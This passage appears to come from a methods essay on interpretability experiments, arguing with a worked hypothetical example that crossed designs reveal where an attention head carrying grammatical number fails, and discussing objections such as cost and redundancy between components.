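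The researcher also states that the explanation fails if the effect in any combination is reliably below half the average effect in sentences with no intervening noun, or if changing only "truck" to "trucks" has an effect reliably above 0.1. Confidence intervals based on the variation between subjects, and adjusted for the number of combinations, determine what counts as reliable. A combination counts only if the unpatched model clearly distinguishes the singular sentence from the plural one, because otherwise there may be no grammatical number for H to carry.

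#### Results and follow-up

Suppose position and frequency make almost no difference, and changing only "truck" has an effect of 0.03. Averaged over position and frequency, the effects of changing the subject's number are:

| Distance | No noun between | Singular noun | Plural noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Six words | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The effects of 0.21 and 0.18 are far below the benchmark of 0.61, so the explanation as stated is wrong. Neither distance nor an intervening noun causes the failure alone. For a singular noun, the interaction between the two factors is $(0.21-0.60)-(0.58-0.62)=-0.35$. A researcher who tested only short sentences like "The pilot near the truck" would have wrongly concluded that the explanation was correct.

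There are two possible reasons for the failure. H may not receive the subject's number in the long sentences, or later layers may ignore what H supplies. To separate them, the researcher patches between sentences of different lengths. Because these sentences differ in more than number, the effect is now the difference between patching in H's output from the plural version and from the singular version of the same source sentence, divided by the target's own singular–plural difference. For sentences with an intervening noun, the results might be:

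| Source of H's output | Into a short sentence | Into a long sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Short sentence | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Long sentence | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The effect depends on the length of the source sentence and hardly at all on the length of the target. Later layers would therefore use H's signal in long sentences if H supplied it, but H supplies little there. If the effect had depended on the target instead, the problem would lie in the later layers. Patching between ordinary pairs can't distinguish these cases, because both sentences in a pair have the same length.

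The unpatched model still chooses the right verb in the long sentences, so something else must supply the number. Patching the other heads might reveal one with an effect of 0.05 in short sentences and 0.40 in long ones with an intervening noun. The revised explanation is that H carries the subject's number unless a long phrase with a noun intervenes, in which case the other head mostly carries it. Because the researcher formed this explanation after seeing the results, it needs a new test with different subjects and phrases.

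Even a perfect result would not rule out the possibility that H carries the whole word "pilots" and a later layer extracts its number, because the effect on "smile" and "smiles" would be the same. The researcher can test this by patching H's output from a sentence about teachers into one about pilots, both plural. If "teach" then becomes more likely as the next word, H carries more than number.

### Objections to crossed designs

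Matched pairs rule out confounds within the pair and are a quick way to find components worth studying. But a pair controls a property such as sentence length by keeping it at one value, so the result may hold only for that value. Salazar and colleagues' results for drawn shapes and photographs show how much this can matter. Word frequency mattered very little in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiment, but they had to vary it to find that out.

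Text has fewer continuous properties than images. There is no word halfway between "key" and "keys", and mixing their activations doesn't create one. But many other properties have a natural order, including the size of a number, the frequency of a word, the distance between two words and the number of intervening nouns. An experiment can still cross a two-valued property with these.

Testing one head in 24 combinations takes a few thousand short runs, which is little computation for a small model. Searching for a new circuit in every condition takes far more, and Bayat Makou and colleagues' pipeline needed about 736 GPU hours. If there are too many combinations to test, the researcher can choose each sentence's property values at random and estimate the average effect of each property and each pair of properties. This method would have detected the interaction between distance and the intervening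 noun, but it can miss effects that depend on three or more properties together.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route from the image to the last token, the model named drawn shapes as accurately as before, although the matched pairs had shown that it normally uses this route. A crossed design doesn't prevent this compensation, so a small effect in every combination could mean either that a component does nothing or that another component always compensates for it. Patching components together as well as separately helps distinguish these cases. If breaking either of two heads alone reduces the logit difference by 5% and breaking both reduces it by 80%, each can replace the other. A crossed design can also reveal inputs for which one route is weak, as the long sentences did for head H. Researchers can then use those inputs to study the other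 route with less interference.
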